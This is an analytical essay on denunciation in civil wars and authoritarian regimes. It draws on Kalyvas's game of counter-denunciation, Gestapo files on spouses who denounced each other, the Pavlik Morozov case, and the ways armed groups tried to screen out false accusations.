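Even private letters may not show what people really thought. In December 1943 the Vichy authorities in the Montpellier region of France opened 4,352 letters that mentioned acts the government classed as terrorism. According to *A Theory of Irregular War I*, 3,976 were hostile to the resistance and only 142 were sympathetic, which contradicted what observers had assumed about French opinion. But anyone who suspected that the censor would read his letter had a reason not to praise the resistance.

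One of Joshi's cases includes both an official statement and a private letter, and they contradict each other. In September 1942 the Gestapo arrested a Jewish man for hiding his yellow star. His non-Jewish wife went to the Gestapo office voluntarily, said she wanted a divorce, and asked for his deportation to Theresienstadt. Around the same time she wrote to him in jail that her heart was full of sorrow and that she thought of him day and night. Joshi believes the letter was a trick to keep him from finding out about the divorce. Or she may have loved him and feared what would happen to her as a Jew's wife. He died in a concentration camp in January 1943.

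People who are denounced have their own reasons to blame malice. The husbands in Joshi's files routinely told the Gestapo that their wives were lying out of revenge, or wanted them out of the way because of another man. After the regime falls, a family whose father died as a collaborator can clear his name by blaming a jealous neighbour, and villagers who must go on living together may find it easier to talk about an old quarrel over a field than about which side everyone was on. The denouncer may also change his story. Sounding loyal was useful during the war, but in a court punishing the old regime's supporters, a private grudge might have been the safer explanation.

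Some motives would be mixed even if everyone testified fully and honestly. Frau Schimmel, a Jewish woman in Düsseldorf with a non-Jewish husband, first came to the Gestapo's attention in late 1940, when a party member complained that she abused her neighbours and spoke against the regime. Investigators found that the Schimmels had given the Rosenthals, who lived in the same house, notice to leave, and that Frau Schimmel was suing Frau Rosenthal for defamation. Frau Rosenthal could no longer remember exactly what Frau Schimmel had said against the state. In 1943 she and two other women tried again, with a letter complaining about liquid manure on a hedge, loud belching and an unfair share of firewood. They called Frau Schimmel "the Jewess" throughout and presented themselves as soldiers' wives who had suffered for their country.

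Frau Rosenthal had a clear private interest in getting rid of the Schimmels. But the women also seem to have believed that a Jew had no right to more firewood than they had, which was the regime's view too. A researcher classifying the motive as private, loyal or unknown could defend any of the three.

Kalyvas makes a similar point about an attack on a police post near Kabul in August 2002, which killed at least fifteen people. The local police chief blamed the Taliban and supporters of al-Qaeda, while other local sources blamed thieves who wanted to control the road, but the gunmen could have been both.

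When the evidence allows either reading, researchers may follow their own sympathies. *A Theory of Irregular War I* describes how observers who favour the rebels tend to attribute help for the rebels to genuine support and help for the government to coercion, while observers who favour the government do the reverse. Researchers may judge denunciation in the same way, seeing people who informed for the side they dislike as spiteful and those who informed for the other side as brave.

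### Pavlik Morozov

The case of Pavlik Morozov, the Soviet boy who supposedly informed on his father, is an extreme example of how differently people can interpret one denunciation. In the official version, he acted out of loyalty. Maxim Gorky told the Communist youth organisation in 1933 that Pavlik had understood that a blood relative could be an enemy of the spirit. The writer Nadezhda Mandelstam met a boy in exile who was sorry that, unlike Pavlik, he had not denounced his parents in time.

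Others saw the story as a sign of moral decay in a state that put up statues to a child for betraying his father. According to rumour, Stalin himself called the boy a little swine. The third reading is the family quarrel that Fitzpatrick described. Pavlik's mother testified that his father used to beat her and took valuables in exchange for forged documents. On this account, Pavlik only confirmed what she had already said, so the motive behind the denunciation may have been hers.

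All three readings assume that the denunciation took place. In the 1980s the dissident writer Yuri Druzhnikov interviewed surviving witnesses and disputed almost every detail of the official story. The historian Catriona Kelly, who later had access to the official archive of the case, disagreed with him about the secret police's part in the murder but agreed that the official version was almost entirely fictional. The evidence she found was sketchy and mostly second-hand, and she doubted that Pavlik had informed on his father at all. She also found no evidence that his relatives killed him, and thought it more likely that he died after a squabble with other teenagers over a gun. Historians have argued for decades about the motive for a denunciation that may never have happened, even though this case had a trial, an archive and living witnesses, all of which most village denunciations lack.

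### How unknown motives change the answer

The largest uncertainty in Mann's figures comes from the 83 denunciations without a recorded motive. To see how much they matter, suppose that 1,000 people denounce someone, 400 out of malice and 600 out of loyalty. The accused often tell the police about an old quarrel, so a researcher can identify 300 of the 400 malicious denouncers. Loyal denouncers have no quarrel to discover, and malicious ones use patriotic language too, so the researcher can confidently identify only 150 of the 600. The researcher records the motives of the other 550 denouncers as unknown.

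| What the researcher does with the 550 unknown cases | Malicious share |
|---|---|
| Counts none of them as malicious | 30% |
| Leaves them out of the calculation | 67% |
| Counts all of them as malicious | 85% |

The true share is 40 percent. Researchers who leave out the unknown cases assume that those cases resemble the known ones, and this assumption turns a minority into a large majority. Leaving the unknown cases out of Mann's figures raises the private share from 37 to 62 percent.

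The error could also be in the other direction. If most people with a grudge hid it better than Frau Hof did, malicious denouncers would be over-represented among the unknown cases, and perhaps among the loyal ones too. Mann describes most of the private denunciations as knowingly false, which suggests that this happened to some extent. The police had a reason to ask about the motive when an accusation proved false, but they could convict on a true one without asking, so a grudge behind a true accusation was less likely to be recorded.

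Researchers could narrow the range by using the court records that Mann had, in addition to Gestapo files, for about a quarter of his cases. If the motives revealed only by the court records were mostly private, many of the 83 unknown motives probably were too. Two people could also code the same files separately, without knowing how the cases ended, to see how often they disagreed about someone like Frau Rosenthal.

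The safest figure for now is a minimum from Mann's Düsseldorf sample, where the files show that at least 80 of the 213 denouncers had a private quarrel. Nothing suggests that Düsseldorf was unusually quarrelsome. Together with the cases from Guatemala, Spain and the Philippines, this is enough to call malice widespread, but it does not show that most denouncers were malicious, even in Düsseldorf. The evidence for civil wars is weaker still, since Balcells's Spanish data are counts of killings and Hart's Irish comparison concerns guilt. This evidence does not support a general percentage, and any such estimate would have to account for the unknown cases.

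## When a grudge becomes a denunciation

During the Greek Civil War, one villager knew which of his left-wing neighbours had caused his uncle's death and could have reported them to the right-wing authorities. He had a motive, though researchers could disagree over whether it was private, political or a product of the war. He kept quiet because partisans were still roaming around the village, he told Kalyvas, and "you did not know what could happen to you".

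Kalyvas thinks motives for denunciation are too common to explain when people denounce one another. Even a fairly harmonious village has people with such motives, and a handful of denouncers is enough to start the killing. Authorities can increase reports with threats and rewards, but people also decide whether to come forward based on the danger they expect to face in their own community.

### Counter-denunciation

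Most denouncers can tolerate their neighbours' contempt. They face greater danger from the victim's family, who may report them to the rival armed actor. Kalyvas calls this counter-denunciation. It works only if the family can reach the rival and the rival can reach the denouncer. The family also has to consider who might take revenge on it.

Whether a grudge becomes a denunciation depends on how firmly one side controls the village. If one side patrols day and night, a person who informs for it has little to fear, because the other side's men cannot reach him. He is much more exposed if both sides come and go. In Greece, a Communist villager complained about this danger to a guerrilla who had put another resident before a "popular court" and beaten him up. He said that the guerrilla was leaving, but the villagers had to stay and would suffer for what the guerrilla had done.

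In Vietnam, the government's intelligence from the countryside declined when it could no longer protect its sources. People with grudges against the revolution presumably hated it as much as before, but David Elliott's history of the war, which Kalyvas quotes, describes how revenge became far riskier for them.

Much of this evidence shows that people feared reprisals, but not that they feared a bereaved family in particular. In Northern Ireland, a widow who saw her husband's killers every day said nothing because she was afraid of them. Her relatives lived nearby and would have had to leave the country if she had spoken. The Vietcong had informants in almost every hamlet who could report a talkative farmer without any family asking them to.

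### A game for two villagers

Later in the book that contains *A Theory of Irregular War I*, Kalyvas presents the decision as a game. Villager A has links to one armed actor and villager B to its rival. Each chooses whether to denounce the other to his own side. A's choice depends on three quantities:

- *x* is what A gains from B's elimination.
- *y* is what A loses if he himself dies.
- *q* is the chance that B's family retaliates by counter-denunciation, which Kalyvas assumes would cost A his life.

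If *p* is the chance that A's side acts on his report and kills B, A's expected gain from denouncing B is

*p*(*x* − *qy*)

A therefore denounces B when *x* is greater than *qy*. The value of *p* affects the size of the expected gain or loss, but not whether it is a gain or a loss. This is a little odd, because Kalyvas also writes that people are unlikely to denounce anyone if they doubt the armed actor will act. In the game, A loses nothing by making a report that leads nowhere, so A might as well make it.

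Kalyvas sets *x* at 33 and *y* at 100, so A's death is about three times as bad for him as B's death is good. He chose these values because he considered them reasonable, and did not measure them. With these values, A benefits on average from denouncing B only if *q* is below 0.33. If *q* is 0.2, A gains 33 and risks an average loss of 20, for a net gain of 13. If *q* is 0.5, the average loss rises to 50, for a net loss of 17.

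The chance of retaliation falls as A's side gains control. Kalyvas draws this relationship as a curve, and the table uses invented values of *q* that roughly follow it. The gains and losses are for a case in which the armed actors act on every report.

| Control of the village | *q* for A | A's net gain | *q* for B | B's net gain | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full control by A's side | 0 | +33 | 1.00 | −67 | Only A denounces |
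| A's side dominant | 0.15 | +18 | 0.85 | −52 | Only A denounces |
| Equal control | 0.50 | −17 | 0.50 | −17 | Neither denounces |
| B's side dominant | 0.85 | −52 | 0.15 | +18 | Only B denounces |
| Full control by B's side | 1.00 | −67 | 0 | +33 | Only B denounces |

When A's side is dominant, it can protect A from B's family, while B's side can do little for B. So A denounces B, and B keeps quiet even if he hates A just as much. The reverse happens when B's side is dominant. Denouncers are safest where one side has full control, but Kalyvas expects few killings there because an armed actor with no rival nearby has reason to ignore denunciations.

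When two sides have equal control of a village, neither can protect its supporters. Two feuding villagers would each like to see the other dead, but neither will accept a one-in-two chance of dying for it, so both stay silent. Kalyvas expects many people in such villages to collaborate with both sides in other ways while refusing to give either a neighbour's name.

The table omits the fourth possible outcome, in which both villagers denounce each other. This outcome requires *q* to be below 0.33 for both of them at once. Kalyvas thinks this could happen only if two strong armed actors could each protect their own supporters in the same village, which he considers very unlikely in a civil war.

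### Is the front line really quiet?

Kalyvas's most surprising prediction is that villagers stay silent under equal control. It depends on his assumption, stated in a footnote, that the chance of retaliation (*q*) is high enough there for the expected loss from it (*qy*) to exceed the gain from denouncing (*x*). If that chance were 0.3 instead of 0.5, each villager would come out 3 ahead by denouncing the other, and villages under equal control would be some of the most dangerous in the war instead of the quietest. The chance could be that low if victims' families usually fled, or if neither armed actor was strong enough to hunt down a particular man.

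The prediction also depends on leaving out self-defence. Kalyvas adds together what A gains by denouncing B and what A loses if B denounces him, as though neither act affected the other. So A's best choice is the same whatever he expects B to do, and he gets no protection by acting first. In a real village, if soldiers shoot B after A denounces him, B can no longer denounce A. Under equal control, A loses 17 on average by denouncing B. But if he thinks there is a one-in-four chance that B is about to denounce him, he loses more than 20 on average by keeping quiet. Two villagers who distrust each other that much could both rush to denounce each other.

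Kalyvas knows that his prediction contradicts the security dilemma, in which frightened people strike first because they cannot be sure the other side won't. He compares the silence to nuclear deterrence, where each side holds back for fear of the response, but that is also the situation in which strategists worry most about a first strike.

Several researchers have since looked at where people died, and Kalyvas reviewed their work in 2012. American military data on Vietnamese hamlets supported his argument. The Vietcong killed selectively much more often in hamlets they mostly controlled than in contested hamlets or ones they fully controlled. Gonzalo Vargas found a different pattern in the Colombian city of Barrancabermeja. The rebels there used selective violence in areas where the two sides were close to equal, and right-wing paramilitaries used it even in neighbourhoods the rebels nearly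 controlled.

Vargas's finding does not necessarily contradict Kalyvas's game, because the paramilitaries got most of their information from guerrillas who had changed sides. Residents may have kept quiet, as Kalyvas predicted, while the paramilitaries relied on these defectors. Rex Douglass's work on Vietnam is harder to reconcile with the prediction. He found that the South Vietnamese government obtained intelligence even in contested and rebel-held areas, and that communities that supplied more of it suffered less indiscriminate violence. If villagers were talking to save themselves from bombardment, the game leaves out a risk of staying silent. However, all these studies measure violence or intelligence in general, and none counts neighbours who denounced one another.

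### Stronger grudges and uncertain futures

Kalyvas designed the game to apply whatever the denouncer's motive. The gain *x* could be revenge on a man who stole a field or a partisan's satisfaction at removing an enemy of the cause. The inequality is the same for both, so the game can't show which motive is more common.

The model also gives every villager the same *x* and *y*, which keeps the theory simple but hides most of the differences between people who denounce and people who don't. Someone with a minor grudge, worth 10 to him, would stay silent whenever *q* was above 0.1, even in villages where his own side was dominant. Most quarrels over a boundary or an insult are probably this minor, which is one reason most grudges never lead to a denunciation. If he valued a rival's death at 60, the limit would rise to 0.6, and he would denounce the rival even under equal control. Kalyvas assumes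 that *x* is always smaller than *y*, but a mother who has lost her only son may not value her own life that highly. If *x* exceeds *y*, no threat of retaliation will stop her.

The villagers in the game also expect control to stay as it is. Suppose A's side is dominant today, so *q* is 0.15, but *q* would rise to 0.85 if the rival took over. If A thinks the chance of a takeover is more than about one in four, his overall risk exceeds 0.33 and he should keep quiet. If people look ahead, then, a war in which towns often change hands should produce fewer denouncers than the table suggests.

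Kalyvas doubts that civilians look far ahead, especially early in a war. A Mozambican man recalled that when the RENAMO rebels reached his village in 1984, they called a meeting and announced that the government would never return. People who had not lived through a civil war had little basis for judging such a claim. In late 1948 a British official reported that peasants in Greek Western Macedonia were living from day to day.

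People may also misjudge the danger they are in now. Kalyvas asked several Greeks why anyone had denounced a neighbour when there was even a small chance of retaliation. They told him to look at how recklessly the locals drove. Someone who ignores a small risk of death will denounce people over trivial grudges.

Finally, Kalyvas takes the balance of control as given, although battles and withdrawals keep changing it. In *Fearon–Kalyvas Model*, Kikuta, Inata and Maekawa (2025) propose combining his account of violence against civilians with James Fearon's theory of why bargaining fails and armies fight.

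### Keeping the denouncer's name secret

The family can make a counter-denunciation only if it knows who the denouncer was, and Kalyvas assumes that it does. If the family has only some chance, *a*, of finding out, A should denounce B when *x* is greater than *aqy*. Under equal control, where *q* is 0.5, he does so if *a* is below 0.66. If the armed actors can hide half of their denouncers, the average loss from retaliation falls from 50 to 25, and each villager gains 8 on average by denouncing the other. Both sides then receive denunciations in a village where people had been too afraid to make them.

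Armed actors take steps to protect the people who inform for them. In the Iraqi town of Aleze, a woman whispered to soldiers that her neighbour disliked Americans and had spoken of having grenades. The soldiers searched the neighbour's house and found nothing. They then made a show of searching the woman's house too, so that the neighbour would not suspect her. In many civil wars, soldiers have brought hooded informers, known in Latin America as *encapuchados*, to pick suspects out of a crowd.

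A hood may not hide an informer in a place where people recognise one another's walk. One informer came hooded with the Germans to a Greek village to point out members of the resistance, but so many people in the square recognised him that he had to take the hood off. Kevin Andrews, who travelled across Greece in 1949, talked to a villager about the men who had killed the villager's sister and her child and still lived in the village. When Andrews asked whether another man knew who had done it, the villager replied, "Of course he does. In a village everything is known."

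A grudge raises the denouncer's risk of retaliation, because people look first at the victim's known enemies. Kalyvas observes that secret political informing is much harder to detect than a denunciation that grows out of a personal quarrel. Suppose two people want the same man dead equally badly, in a village under equal control. The first has been suing him for years, so his family would have a 90 percent chance of identifying her. The second is a quiet party loyalist with no known quarrel, so the chance would be only 20 percent. Their average losses from retaliation would be 45 for the first and 10 for the second, so with *x* at 33, only the loyalist reports him.

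Motive therefore matters more in the game than Kalyvas intended. If a known quarrel makes a denouncer easy to identify, the few denunciations that occur under equal control should come disproportionately from people with political motives or well-hidden grudges, while open enemies wait until their own side is dominant. Nobody seems to have tested this. Families would also sometimes take revenge on the wrong person, because the woman with the lawsuit would remain the obvious suspect even when the loyalist had made the report.

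### The dark face of social capital

Kalyvas (2012) considers intimacy essential to civil war, although people often think close communities protect against violence. In *Intimacy*, the online edition of a chapter from his 2006 book, he quotes a Greek villager: "All the terrible things come from inside the village, not from outside." Even a foreign army soon gains local allies, who have local rivals of their own.

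Social scientists use the term "social capital" for the ties of acquaintance and trust that help people cooperate, and they usually consider it a benefit. Kalyvas calls malicious denunciation the "dark face" of social capital. A denouncer has to know something about the person he names, and he knows most about the people he lives and works with. When Romania and East Germany opened their secret police files, many people found that friends, colleagues or relatives had informed on them.

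Regular contact also gives people reasons to dislike each other. Bergemann draws on the sociologist Roger Gould, who argued that conflict is most likely between people of about the same rank. A landlord clearly outranks a servant, but the order between two smallholders is unclear, so either may hear the other's remark about a harvest as a claim to be the better man. People also judge how well they are doing by comparing themselves with those around them, so a neighbour's ruin can feel like a gain in a way that a stranger's does not.

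The sociologist Donald Black proposed that the closer two people are, the more likely they are to settle a dispute informally instead of turning to the law. Relatives can mediate between cousins, and neighbours who need each other at harvest have a reason to make peace. Bergemann thinks voluntary denunciation contradicts Black's claim. After the Spanish Inquisition stopped offering protection to denouncers, about half the complaints in his sample were about someone the denouncer knew well.

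But those figures describe whom people named after they had decided to go to the inquisitor. Neighbours who settled their quarrels among themselves left no record. If a village has a thousand disputes between people who know each other well and ten end in a denunciation, Black is right about 99 percent of the disputes, and Bergemann may still find that most denouncers knew their victims. To find out whether close ties produce more denunciation overall, a researcher would have to compare close-knit and loosely knit villages under the same armed actor.

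In the game, close ties create grudges and give people the knowledge to act on them, but they also make the denouncer easier to identify. Being identified matters little when one side can protect its supporters and a great deal when neither can. The same small village might therefore produce many denouncers under a strong garrison and almost none when two armies share control of it.

### Chimbal and Ermioni

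Chimbal, the Guatemalan town where almost no one died under army occupation, does not fit this expectation. The army was in charge, which should have made informing fairly safe, but if the residents were right, nobody informed.

A town avoids denunciations entirely only if every resident refrains. Suppose a town has 2,000 adults, each with a one-in-500 chance of denouncing someone during an occupation. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody does it is about 2 percent. This is why Kalyvas doubts that solidarity alone can prevent denunciation.

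However, people in a small town do not decide independently. Watanabe's informants described themselves as good Christian believers "of whatever persuasion", so they seem to have shared an idea of decent behaviour across their churches. If everyone in a town regards informing as a disgrace, a person suffers shame or guilt as soon as he makes a report, whether or not the army acts on it. Suppose this counts as a loss of 15 and *q* is only 0.05. A man who is certain the army will kill his rival still informs, because his average gain of 28 exceeds that loss. If he thinks the army acts on only half the reports it receives, his average gain falls to 14 and he keeps quiet. A shared norm could thus hold in a town like Chimbal without being especially strong, as long as people were unsure that informing would get them what they wanted.

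It is also possible that people in Chimbal did inform. During his fieldwork in Greece, Kalyvas met several people who admitted taking part in violence and other unsavoury activities, but nobody who openly admitted to denouncing someone. Residents would probably give a visitor the same account whether their town had a few secret denouncers or none. The low number of deaths in Chimbal is better evidence that people there did not inform, though the army may have had other reasons for leaving the town alone.

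The assembly of Ermioni, a Greek town, first voted to let the Germans deport more than half of fifteen local prisoners. The town was so small that most of the assembly's members must have known the prisoners or their families, but these ties did not prevent the decision.

The secret ballot hid each voter from the families as well as a hood would have, and it let each voter think of himself as one voice in eighty. The general surprise at the result suggests that some members voted for something they would not have defended aloud. The smaller committee, whose members the families could more easily hold responsible, freed everyone.

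This is what the game would predict, but the committee had also learned that the Germans had shot Kranidi's prisoners on their own initiative, which the assembly had not known. Releasing everyone was therefore a practical way to prevent killings the townspeople had not agreed to. Committee members who had been willing to see a neighbour deported may have been unwilling to see him shot, whatever they thought his family might do.

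The danger of retaliation was real. When the rebels later returned to Ermioni, the townspeople asked the former prisoners to intercede to prevent reprisals, and they did. If the assembly's vote had stood, these men would have been deported, and the rebels would have met their families instead.

### Letting others do the killing

People can vote to deport a neighbour or denounce him to a patrol without touching him. Kalyvas argues that most people strongly dislike committing violence themselves, and that in most societies no custom of blood feud obliges them to. Many who hate a neighbour would never kill him, even if they were sure of getting away with it. In a civil war, they can give his name to armed men who are willing to kill.

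The numbers from the game illustrate how much difference this makes. Suppose that killing a rival by hand would mean a loss of 40 for A in danger and revulsion, even if nobody ever took revenge. The rival's death is worth only 33 to him, so he never does it. If whispering a name means a loss of only 5, in bad conscience, he will do that whenever *q* is below 0.28. He can therefore become a denouncer in any village where his side is dominant, even though he would never kill the rival himself.

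The denouncer may not feel that he has done much, since the local committee that passes on his report and the soldier who fires share the responsibility. The anthropologists Sharika Thiranagama and Tobias Kelly, whom Bergemann quotes, think people who avoid open conflict with their neighbours in ordinary life are relieved when an outside power uses violence against those neighbours for them. Armed actors often insist on this arrangement because they want to control the killing. The Chinese Communist Party put its district committees in charge of eliminating "traitors" and forbade independent revenge killings, so a villager who wanted revenge had to persuade the committee.

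A Spanish woman described a gunman in Zamora who had killed her father and many others during the civil war. She called him a beast who was paid to kill and often did not know who his victims were. But she blamed the death of one woman he shot on the person who had denounced the victim.

The victim's relatives, like the denouncer, can have an armed group kill for them. An elderly widow could not kill the man who informed on her husband, but she could give his name to the other side. If relatives had to kill the denouncer themselves, most families would do nothing, *q* would be low even where control was equal, and denouncing a neighbour would be fairly safe. Kalyvas's prediction of silence therefore depends on revenge being easy.

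## Whether armed actors can detect false accusations

A villager can get a patrol to kill for him only if it acts on what he tells it. He can use soldiers against almost anyone unless they can reliably tell true accusations from false ones, in which case he can use them only against people who really helped the enemy. Armed actors have long known this and have tried many procedures for detecting false accusations, which are called screening here.

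### Knowing that people lie

American officers in Iraq often realised that local people were using them. *A Theory of Irregular War I* quotes one estimate that only one in a hundred tips from Iraqi intelligence had worked out. Captain John Prior understood that he had become part of a family feud. A soldier in Tal Afar suspected that local informers just picked out people from other tribes or people who owed them money. Another officer heard so many contradictory stories from informers and their victims that he gave up hope of finding out the truth.

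A soldier at someone's door can ask questions and look around, but a pilot has little chance of discovering that an accusation is false. Some American advisers in Vietnam objected to letting paid Vietnamese informers set off air raids on villages. "No agent ever calls an airstrike on his own village," one remarked. False accusations could also lead to air strikes in Afghanistan, where Kalyvas describes local factions accusing each other of being Taliban or al-Qaeda.

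A Guatemalan officer tried to prevent false accusations in a speech to villagers. He told them to tie up the real guerrillas, who had stayed away from the meeting, and bring them to him. But he did not want honourable people, or anyone with whom the villagers had a quarrel "over a piece of land, over a cow, over a woman, over money". He had probably heard such accusations before. But he relied on the villagers to decide who was a guerrilla, and those with grudges were unlikely to mention them.

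An officer who knows that many accusations are false still doesn't know which ones. Kalyvas cites research suggesting that people have more practice at deceiving others than at detecting deception. The officer also usually lacks the denouncer's knowledge of the village.

Enemies, as well as civilians, can exploit an armed actor that believes false accusations. During the Algerian war of independence, the French skilfully encouraged Algerians to suspect one another. A local commander of the FLN, the main rebel organisation, is said to have had as many as 3,000 people executed, most of them innocent, in a campaign that began in 1958 and 1959. He presumably thought he was protecting the rebellion, but the executions helped the French army.

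In other cases the armed actor knows the accusation is false. A policeman in Punjab, for example, knew that a terrorism charge was false but collected the reward anyway, so he and the denouncer were using each other. Better screening would have helped a soldier who was deceived into chasing an innocent man over a stolen cow, but the policeman did not want it.

### Committees and outsiders

The simplest way to detect a false accusation is to ask someone who knows the village. A member of a rebel committee in Greece told Kalyvas about a young man who had fallen in love with a girl whose brother interfered. The young man kept reporting that the brother was speaking against the organisation, and the committee member ignored the reports. Committees in the smaller communities of revolutionary France also usually tried to ignore or play down accusations that obviously came from personal interests.

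An officer from outside would probably not have known about the girl. The committee member had judged the young man's motive, but the brother might still have been speaking against the organisation. A committee that rejects every accusation from a known enemy will reject some true ones, because people often watch their enemies closely.

Committee members also have relatives, land and enemies, so a central authority that lets local people check accusations needs some way of checking on those people too. In San Pedro la Laguna, the agents who faked guerrilla activity were the people the army relied on for local knowledge. Although the Vietcong was highly disciplined, some people in Vietcong areas used their authority to settle private feuds. In 1919 Lenin complained that the Cheka, the Bolshevik secret police, was executing everyone it disliked in Ekaterinoslav and blackmailing people who had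 already paid it bribes.

An armed actor can send in outsiders who have no stake in local feuds. The Union army's inspector general visited Missouri in 1864 and found that many soldiers there had suffered at the hands of rebels and wanted to punish particular enemies. He recommended troops from other states, who did not have three years of grudges to avenge. The South Vietnamese government appointed police chiefs in Phu Yen who knew nobody in the province. An American adviser explained that any vendettas these men had would be in their home areas.

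Armed outsiders have no local feuds to pursue, but they also can't tell when someone else is pursuing one. To learn why someone made an accusation, they have to ask the residents, whose feuds are the reason for sending outsiders.

### Witnesses, names and appeals

During the Mau Mau rebellion in Kenya, the British officer Frank Kitson worried that hooded informers would use accusations to settle old scores. The British therefore used several informers at once, expecting that two or three would recognise any genuine terrorist, but that nobody would support an accusation made out of a private grudge. Kitson described the procedure as laborious. It may not have been the general rule, because a historian of the rebellion writes that accusations, including those by hooded informers, needed no corroboration.

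Several witnesses are more reliable than one only if they judge independently. Three men from the same family can agree beforehand on whom to accuse, and if they wear hoods, an officer may not know that they are related.

An armed actor can also deter liars by exposing accusers to public scrutiny. American commanders in Tal Afar planned to circulate a list of 1,400 people with suspected links to the insurgents and ask local sheikhs to confirm or deny each name. They dropped the plan because few sheikhs would do either in front of other Iraqis. Naming accusers exposes them to retaliation, which discourages honest denouncers as well as malicious ones.

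Appeals give the accused a chance to explain who hates them and why. The Chinese Communists introduced appeal procedures, but the police made the arrests, investigated the cases and largely decided who was guilty, so there was no effective check on them. The Party also suspended appeals in times of crisis. After the revolution, one official backed a malicious accusation and forced a villager to sell his property to pay the accuser. A committee later reversed the verdict, but Kalyvas thinks this would be exceptional in a civil war. Because trials were complicated and captives were awkward to keep, armed groups in Colombia preferred to execute suspected collaborators on the spot, which left no chance to appeal.

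### Punishing false accusers

Kalyvas thinks the best remedy is probably to check accusations against other evidence and punish people who make false ones. The Chinese Communists condemned false accusers as traitors. Italian partisans executed people who had joined them to carry out personal vendettas. In the occupied Soviet Union, the German army imprisoned false accusers and had some of them whipped in front of entire villages.

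Punishment of a false accuser may come too late to save the victim. In the Japanese-occupied Philippines, a man who wanted to get rid of a village official got a soldier drunk and told him that the official had been receiving letters from town. The soldier shot the official without checking the story. Once the soldier was sober, he fetched the informant and shot him too.

Punishing false accusers can also deter honest ones. A farmer who saw strangers enter his neighbour's house at night may be right that they were guerrillas, but he can't prove it and may not want to risk a whipping. The punishment also doesn't affect a malicious denouncer who tells the truth. Dörner (2001), in *NS-Herrschaft und Denunziation*, points out that German courts under the Nazis prosecuted false accusations, while true ones were in principle exempt. A spiteful neighbour who had heard a real joke about Hitler could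 safely report it.

It is hard to know how often armed actors check what people tell them. Stuart Herrington, who worked in the Phoenix programme in Vietnam, claimed that the overwhelming majority of its captures were based on tangible and credible evidence. Another American adviser said that people did falsify evidence and target personal enemies, and that this usually led to some form of disciplinary action when it was discovered. Both accounts can be true, but neither adviser could have counted the false accusations that went undetected.

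Kalyvas found very few examples of armed actors checking denunciations effectively in civil wars, especially outside areas they fully controlled. Checking requires a competent bureaucracy and the freedom to move around and question people. An army fighting for a village has neither, although contested villages are where it most needs to know who is helping the enemy.

### The Gestapo's rules for married couples

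The Gestapo became concerned about people who denounced their husbands and wives. On 24 February 1941, according to Joshi, its Berlin headquarters wrote to all local offices about denunciations among relatives, particularly married couples. The new rules required more thorough inquiries, and anyone who denounced a spouse had to state under oath whether divorce proceedings had begun or were being considered.

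In November 1944 the justice minister, Thierack, reduced what people could hope to gain by denouncing their spouses. He told judges that nobody had a general duty to report a spouse on every suspicion, and that in milder cases the community had a greater interest in preserving trust between husband and wife. In serious cases, such as high treason or undermining military morale, he said duty to the community came first. But even a denunciation that uncovered a serious crime did not automatically entitle the denouncer to win a divorce case.

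Gestapo officers spent a good deal of time on these inquiries. Joshi found that in some 20-page files, 15 or more pages dealt with the real motive. The woman who had asked for her Jewish husband's deportation claimed that the marriage was over. Officers jailed her for 21 days because her loving letter to him contradicted this, but the discovery did not save him.

Non-Jewish husbands could also be condemned even when officials knew that the accuser had a private motive. In October 1944 a woman whom Joshi calls Hilda Berthold went to the local Nazi Party leader several times to report her husband's remarks against the state. The party did not take her seriously because it knew she had been seeing other men while he was at the front. In February 1945 he came home unexpectedly and found a soldier in the house. After a violent fight, she reported him again, this time for undermining military morale.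 The court wanted to release him for lack of evidence, but sentenced him to death after she repeated her statements under oath. The war ended before he could be executed.

The outcome depended heavily on who was accused. Joshi found that an "Aryan" husband could hope to escape punishment if his wife was the only witness, and that a clean record or army service helped him. If he was a Communist, her word could be enough. A Pole could expect harsh treatment whether or not the charge was proved, even if the accuser had an obvious personal motive. A Jew brought to the Gestapo at the height of the deportations had no hope.

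Armed actors in civil wars often take a similar shortcut, which Kalyvas calls "secondary" profiling. Once they have a list of names, they look for visible signs of disloyalty. Indian security forces in Punjab looked for young Sikh men with long beards and turbans. The Contras, rebels who fought Nicaragua's Sandinista government, suspected rural schoolteachers and health workers, and the Vietcong suspected people who travelled to market towns. These signs are easy to check, but denouncers can see them too and may find it easy to get a bearded rival arrested. An army that relies heavily on such signs is again punishing people for the group they belong to.

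### What a check can achieve

Even a good check can leave an armed actor punishing many innocent people. Suppose an army receives 40 reports from a contested district, of which 10 are true and 30 are malicious and false. If it acts on all of them, only 25 percent of the people it punishes are guilty. If it first applies a check that passes 90 percent of true reports and 20 percent of false ones, nine true reports and six false ones pass, which raises the guilty share to 60 percent.

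The army uses the same check in a district it controls completely. Hardly anyone there helps the enemy, so the army receives only one true report. But people there have as many private quarrels as people anywhere else, and they still send 30 false reports.

| | Contested district | Fully controlled district |
|---|---|---|
| True reports | 10 | 1 |
| False reports | 30 | 30 |
| Accuracy without the check | 25% | 3% |
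| True reports that pass, on average | 9 | 0.9 |
| False reports that pass, on average | 6 | 6 |
| Accuracy with the check | 60% | 13% |

The check is equally good in both districts, but in the second it leaves almost seven innocent people accused for every guilty one. If only one tip in a hundred were true, as in the estimate from Iraq, the same check would raise the share of true tips to only about 4 percent.

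A second check with the same error rates would raise accuracy from 60 to 87 percent in the contested district and from 13 to 40 percent in the other, provided its mistakes are independent of those of the first. But if the second check is a hooded man from the same clan as the first, he may repeat the first man's lies, and the army would then have two witnesses against each person without any gain in accuracy.

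The army could also make its check stricter, but then more guilty people would go free. A check that passed half the true reports and 5 percent of the false ones would make 77 percent of the contested district's punishments accurate, but it would free five of the ten people who were helping the enemy. Armed actors often find that unacceptable. An Italian partisan asked how his side could wait for proof of betrayal when the proof might be the death or arrest of a comrade. Some Vietnamese insurgents had the slogan "Better to kill mistakenly than release mistakenly." In 2003 the Colombian government arrested 74 people in one small town because of a single denunciation by a man whom many residents accused of malice.

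### Why an actor in full control might ignore reports

The second district illustrates a prediction in *A Theory of Irregular War I*. Kalyvas expects an armed actor to use violence when it gains more than it loses by removing and deterring the enemy's helpers. Where the armed actor has full control, the enemy is absent and few people can help it, so most denunciations are probably false. The armed actor can also watch people directly. Kalyvas therefore expects it to ignore denunciations, and he adds in a footnote that he expects people to stop making them after a few have led to nothing.

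This is why his theory predicts little killing in the places where denouncers are safest. The Vietnamese hamlet data fit the prediction, but they do not show whether the Vietcong ignored malicious reports in the hamlets they fully controlled or received few reports of any kind.

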